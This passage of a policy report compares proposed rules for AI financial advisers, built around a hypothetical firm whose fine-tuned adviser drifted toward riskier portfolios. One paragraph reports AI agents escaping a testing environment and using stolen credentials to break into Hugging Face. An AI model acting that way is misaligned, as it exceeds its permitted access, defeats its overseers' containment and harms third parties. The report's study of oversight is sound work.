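The enforcement cases don't support offsetting one client's gain against another's loss and reporting that clients as a group broke even. Two Sigma repaid the funds that lost money even though others had gained more. AXA Rosenberg's repayment went to the 608 portfolios that the error had harmed, and the order gives no figure for any gains among the other 813. Cornerstone's method does seem to offset good months against bad ones within a single account, which is reasonable because the same client had both.

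An error that raises and lowers clients' wealth by equal amounts costs the firm money, because it pays for the losses and keeps none of the gains. A client with a 55% limit on stocks who holds 65% is exposed to a loss she said she could not accept, though a firm that has done well in a rising market may conclude that it has nothing to repair. The firm needs to tell her before the market falls, but she may not want to hear it because the riskier portfolio has been making her money.

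## Proposed rules for AI financial agents

Most of the rules relevant to Tarn Hill's case are older than language models. Newer texts, such as FINRA's notes on AI agents and the OCC's November framework for bank examiners, suggest controls without requiring them. Regulators, scholars and state officials have proposed going further, with quite different controls, few of which would have revealed the move from 52% to 65% in stocks.

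| Control | Main example | Who would have to act | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove conflicts of interest | The SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics | Brokers and advisers | Withdrawn in June 2025 |
| Test before release and after changes | Singapore's draft guidelines on AI risk | All kinds of financial firm | Draft published in November 2025 |
| Examine or license the model | Proposals by legal scholars and economists | The firm or developer, and a regulator | Academic work |
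| Put duties on suppliers | The EU AI Act and the state attorneys general's appeal | Developers of models | The Act applies in stages; the appeal went to Congress in September 2026 |
| Add nothing | The position of the SEC and FINRA | Firms, under their existing duties | Current American policy |

### Conflicts of interest

In July 2023 the SEC, then under Gary Gensler, proposed a rule on what it called predictive data analytics. One worry was that a trading app could learn which messages make a customer trade and use them to raise the broker's income. *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), a summary by the law firm Vedder Price, describes the aim as stopping firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firms and harm the investors.

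The rule would have required a firm to take four steps:

1. Identify the technology it uses to predict or guide investors' behaviour when it deals with them.
2. Test that technology before first use, before any material modification and periodically afterwards, to find out whether it takes the firm's own interest into account.
3. If it does, decide whether it puts the firm's interest ahead of the investor's.
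4. If so, eliminate the effect or neutralise it. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough.

Suppose a broker's model chooses between two nearly identical funds, one of which pays the broker 0.2% a year. If the payment is among the model's inputs and the model recommends that fund more often, the broker would have had to delete the input or correct for it.

The second step would require a firm to test a model each time it makes a material change, which no current SEC rule expressly requires. But the tester would have passed Tarn Hill's new version, after checking whether the adviser favoured products that pay the firm and finding no sign of it. Tarn Hill charges the same 0.25% fee on stocks and bonds, and its model has no information about fees. More stocks would bring the firm slightly more money, since the $52 million that moves into them should earn an extra 4% a year, or about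 $2.1 million. The fee on that is $5,200, and nobody trained the model to pursue it.

Tarn Hill's own interest might also have been relevant, because it presumably wanted the warmer tone partly to keep its clients. The SEC defined a conflict so broadly that training a model for that purpose could have counted as one. Someone comparing the two versions to see whether the friendlier one put the firm first might then have found the 13-point shift by chance. If a supplier's update had caused the same shift, Tarn Hill would have had no such motive for anyone to investigate.

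The proposal would have suited Schwab's and Ally's cash holdings much better, because those firms did profit from the allocation.

Critics objected mainly to the proposal's breadth. *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, a law firm's post, quotes a definition of the technology that extends to any "correlation matrix, or similar method or process". Under that wording, a firm might have had to test and keep records on a spreadsheet that ranks funds. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401k Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Critics also disliked the fourth step, because securities law often lets a firm keep a conflict of interest that it properly discloses. The SEC's two Republican commissioners at the time, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the proposal.

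The SEC formally withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025 (*Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). Swan and Appelman point out in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (2025) that the agency would need a new proposal, with a new round of public comment, to return to the subject. If it does, a small change to the second step would make the rule far more useful for AI advisers whose attitude to risk changes. The firm would test for any unexplained change in its advice, regardless of who gained from it.

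### Testing before release and after each change

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Unlike the American banking agencies' April guidance, they include generative AI. They also include AI agents, and they apply to every kind of financial institution, from large banks to small advisers. Under the draft, a firm should find out where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Uses with higher ratings should have stronger controls, including testing before release, monitoring afterwards and managing changes. MAS proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt after it issued a final text.

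Tarn Hill's adviser would rate highly on all three measures. The Singapore draft rates the adviser as a whole rather than each change to it. Under SR 11-7, the old American bank guidance, an engineer could have judged a change of tone immaterial. Under the draft, the same change would affect a system that the firm had already marked as important, so someone should at least look at it. But the draft leaves the choice of tests largely to the firm, so a Singaporean Tarn Hill could test for accuracy and offensive language, find both satisfactory, and release the 65%.

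MAS's 2018 guidelines on digital advice in Singapore are older but fit the case more closely. Under them, a robo-adviser should test its algorithm before launch and again when the algorithm changes. On a plain reading, this covers the fine-tune whether or not the change is material. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS takes it into account when assessing a firm.

Such testing mostly takes staff time, since running the panel costs almost nothing. If a compliance officer needs half a day to read the results and write up a decision, ten updates a year take a working week. A small firm could reasonably object to doing this for every corrected typo, but it could automate the comparison and involve a person only when the advice changes. A harder problem is that a firm can't test after a change it doesn't know about, such as a supplier's unannounced update, so the rule would also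 have to require tests at fixed intervals.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said that it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on its existing ones, including the Consumer Duty. Through its AI Live Testing programme, which began in 2025, it advises selected firms as they try out AI systems in real markets. In January 2026 the FCA also opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services in the longer term. That month the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happens, and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI.

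If Tarn Hill took part in the live testing, an official might well ask how the adviser's portfolios compare with the previous version's. But the programme is voluntary and includes few firms. It also helps most around a first release, while the shift in Tarn Hill's adviser came from a later improvement that seemed trivial.

Britain's "targeted support" rules, which have little to do with AI, might expose the shift more reliably. Since April 2026, they have allowed authorised firms to make the same suggestion to a whole group of customers with similar circumstances. The firm has to define the groups and the suggestions in advance. If it used a language model only to deliver them, anyone could check the written suggestion and see that 65% in place of 52% was an error. The customer would lose a good deal, though, because the suggestion wouldn't be tailored to her.

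American advisers have no official test of this kind, so vendors have begun to write their own. *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026) describes nine questions that DeepVest, which sells an AI platform to advisers, has drawn from the SEC's latest examination priorities and a US Treasury risk framework released in February. One is whether a tool gives the same answer to the same question in different sessions. This is close to the test needed, but the result depends on when the firm asks. A firm that asked in March and again in late April would get 52% and then 65%, while one that asked twice in April would get matching answers and pass the tool. The nine questions don't cover whether the vendor will say when its model has changed. DeepVest does recommend repeating all nine regularly for portfolio recommendations, which would help if the firm kept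 its earlier answers.

### Examining or licensing the model

Human advisers usually have to pass an exam, and several scholars have suggested something similar for software. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a federal agency that would approve some algorithms before anyone could sell them, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. Baker and Dellaert (2018), in *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry*, argued that regulators themselves need the expertise to assess the algorithms and data behind automated advice.

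A written exam would measure only knowledge, like the accuracy test in a bank's validation. A practical exam would be better. The regulator could give each model a set of client profiles and grade the portfolios it recommends. Keeping the profiles secret would stop firms from tuning their models to them.

Even an exam might miss the shift if the examiner grades each version separately, because both 52% and 65% could be acceptable advice for a moderate client. The regulator would detect the difference only by keeping the old answers and comparing the new ones with them, which would make the exam a government-run test panel.

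Licensing also delays updates. If each approval took 60 days and a firm could submit only one version at a time, the firm could release about six updates a year, including fixes for faults. If 1,000 firms each wanted ten updates, the regulator would receive 10,000 applications. A supplier could also withdraw an approved model before the regulator had approved its successor, and any firm using it would then have to stop giving advice.

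The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI make certain changes without applying again for each one. A manufacturer submits a plan with its original application, setting out the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results it will accept. A similar plan for Tarn Hill might allow changes of tone if the average share of stocks, measured on 200 fixed clients, stayed within 2 percentage points of the approved version. The fine-tune would have failed this test on the first run, without an official having to step in. The ten updates of 1.3 points each would have failed at the second update. The regulator would review one plan per firm, but it would still need a way to check that firms carried out their plans honestly.

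Other researchers want to build the adviser's duties into the model. Ross and Lo's tests of OpenAI models follow *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* (Lo and Ross, 2024), which names three obstacles to using language models as financial advisers: giving them expertise they can adapt to a client's situation, making them trustworthy, and making them comply with regulation. Lo and Ross think the long record of securities law, much of it a response to particular abuses, could help teach a model what an honest adviser must not do. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for designing and auditing systems that act in the interests of the people they serve. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) tested whether models understand such duties by having them assess conduct described in court opinions. The best model then available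 was right about 78% of the time.

This work probably would not have prevented the move to 65%. A fiduciary owes both loyalty and care, and research on AI fiduciaries tends to treat disloyalty as the danger. If the fine-tune only made Tarn Hill's model more optimistic, the model could recommend 65% while remaining completely loyal to the client. A lower aversion to risk is closer to a breach of loyalty, because the model then replaces the client's attitude to risk with its own. But a test of whether the model recognises misconduct in a court case would be unlikely to detect that, because the model could describe the duty perfectly and still recommend the wrong portfolio.

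In their June letter, House Democrats raised the possibility of a legal duty on the provider to act in the user's best interest. This would let a harmed client sue the provider, but it would not ensure she knew that the advice had changed.

### Duties on suppliers

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for a list of "high-risk" uses. In finance, the list covers assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It does not include investment advice, so an AI system that advises customers on investments is generally not high-risk.

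The requirements for uses on this list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The delay matters to an adviser like Tarn Hill's only if the EU adds investment advice to the list. Adding it would bring duties on risk management, logs and human oversight, and the provider would have to assess the system's compliance before release. The provider would have to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A friendlier tone does not alter the purpose, but whether it affects compliance depends on what it does to the advice. The firm would therefore have to compare the two versions to find out whether the law required it to reassess the new one, a circularity that SR 11-7 also had.

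Since August 2025 the Act has also placed duties on the suppliers of general-purpose models, whatever the models are used for. A supplier must give the companies that build on its model up-to-date documents about what the model can and cannot do. The supplier could use these documents to warn that updates may change how much risk the model recommends, but the Act does not require it to measure this. Tarn Hill would not become a supplier by fine-tuning the model. The European Commission suggests in its guidelines that a company becomes a supplier when its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and fine-tuning on a set of polite replies takes a tiny fraction of that.

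European investors therefore still depend mainly on MiFID II. ESMA confirmed in 2024 that firms using AI remain bound by it.

In the United States, state officials have asked for much broader duties on developers. A bipartisan group of 26 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to the leaders of Congress on 23 September 2026, as Connecticut Daily Intel (2026), in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, reports. New York's Letitia James led the group. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists their demands:

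- federal oversight of safety tests and standards, led by experts and based on consistent benchmarks;
- a uniform response to incidents, led by the government, with public findings;
- experienced people at AI companies who can make safety decisions without regard to profit;
- international cooperation on the pace of development;
- no federal override of state laws, and power for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

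The letter followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a library of AI models. The attorneys general blame the way developers train such agents, which they say encourages reckless methods by rewarding the agents for reaching a goal. Tarn Hill's adviser, by contrast, stayed within its permissions and answered the question the client asked.

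Federal benchmarks could include a set of investment clients, but an agency worried about escaped agents would probably not test for that first. A public system for reporting incidents could also miss the problem, because someone has to recognise an incident before reporting it, and nobody at Tarn Hill did. The demand about state law may matter most to the client, because she would probably need state law to recover her losses, and a federal statute that displaced it could leave her worse off. Developers that want a single national standard would prefer that federal law displace state law.

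A narrower duty would help Tarn Hill more than anything on the list. Suppliers would have to give every version of a model its own name, announce each change, and keep the previous version available for, say, six months. Tarn Hill could then run its panel on both versions whenever the name changed. Suppliers would object to the cost of running old models, which occupy chips that newer ones could use. They might also want to withdraw a version quickly if it proved dangerous, so the duty would need an exception for that. The duty would not cover changes that Tarn Hill makes itself, including the friendlier tone.

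### The case for adding nothing

The SEC's current leaders think the existing duties are enough. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has called the agency's mandate to protect investors "technology neutral" (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, 2026). FINRA takes the same view of its own rules.

Atkins (2026) made the fullest version of the argument last spring in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He places AI in a line of inventions, including the telegraph and the ticker tape, that each seemed at the time to need a new system of safeguards. He accepts that opaque models are hard to understand and that errors could spread quickly if many firms use the same tools. But he says that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", and that the SEC will not tell them which models to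 use or make current technology the future standard. He points to the electronic trading systems of the 1990s, which the SEC let develop for several years under case-by-case letters before it wrote rules to fit them. Declining to write a rule now therefore does not exclude one later.

The enforcement cases support his view. The SEC relied on general duties in dealing with AXA Rosenberg's coding error and Two Sigma's altered parameters, and a rule written for language models would have covered neither. Such a rule would also lead to disputes over whether a particular system counted as a language model, whereas the duty of care applies to the 65% no matter what produced it.

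A detailed rule can also do harm once it is out of date. Suppose that in 2023 the SEC had required firms to test a model's attitude to risk with a set of simple gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most newer models answer such questions with something close to the average payoff, so a firm could now pass the test before and after a change that moved its clients by 13 points. It could then show the examiner that it had passed. A general duty of care doesn't give the firm that protection, and the standard of care rises without any new rule as more experiments on accidental shifts appear.

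Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, has applied the same thinking to advisers. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he said the industry had dealt with concerns about earlier algorithmic and quantitative models through common disclosures and accepted compliance practices. He conceded that worries about liability were slowing the use of AI. *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026), from The Professions Cloud, an online guide for professionals, reports that in October the division's director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance.

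Daly's comparison with earlier models has a weak point. SEC examiners found faults at nearly all the robo-advisers they visited, even though those firms, unlike a language model, had written rules to check. The accepted practices he has in mind were also built around code and disclosures, and at Tarn Hill both would look in order the day after the fine-tune.

He has set one limit, saying in January that models that can carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). This is sensible advice for an agent that trades by itself, but following it would not have exposed the shift in attitude to risk, for the same reason that a supervisor who reviews trades one at a time would probably miss it.

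General duties are hard to rely on mainly because someone has to discover the breach, and neither clients nor examiners are likely to notice this one. But even if an examiner had only a one-in-fifty chance of finding an untested shift, and the penalty were Ally's $500,000, the expected penalty would be $10,000, far more than the cost of a year of weekly panel runs. A firm that did this calculation would run the panel even with a good deal of staff time added, so firms that don't run it have most likely never thought of it.

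This suggests that official guidance could achieve much of what a rule would. If the SEC's staff published one sentence telling advisers to compare the advice before and after any change to a model, most compliance officers would hear of it within weeks. The guidance would not be binding or lock in any technology, but a firm could no longer claim that nobody recognised the risk. Telling advisers not to wait for guidance makes clear that they are responsible for their models, but a firm can respond by testing for invented facts and leaks of client data without ever comparing the portfolios a model recommends before and after a change.

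Randall reports that about 72% of firms in a 2026 survey of investment advisers' compliance testing said they had increased their testing of AI, the largest yearly rise for any subject in the survey. Supporters of neutral rules can fairly cite this as evidence that firms respond without a mandate. But the figure doesn't show what the firms test, and AI note-taking in client meetings is a common worry.

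Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top American bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have also been questioning banks about their use of advanced models. The regulators want to know, for example, whether banks use Chinese models and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank could answer both questions fully without mentioning what its AI adviser recommends. More formal guidance may follow in some countries.

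The SEC seems unlikely to change course soon. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee wanted companies to define what they mean by AI and report how they use it. Atkins replied that existing rules require companies to disclose such information if it is material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Peirce also saw no need for specific guidance, as The D&O Diary (2025) reports. The dispute concerned public companies, but the same reasoning would apply to advisers. An opinion piece in Advisor Perspectives (2026), critical of the SEC's inaction, noted in May that two seats on the commission were vacant with no nominations in progress, and that another full term would keep Atkins in charge until 2031.
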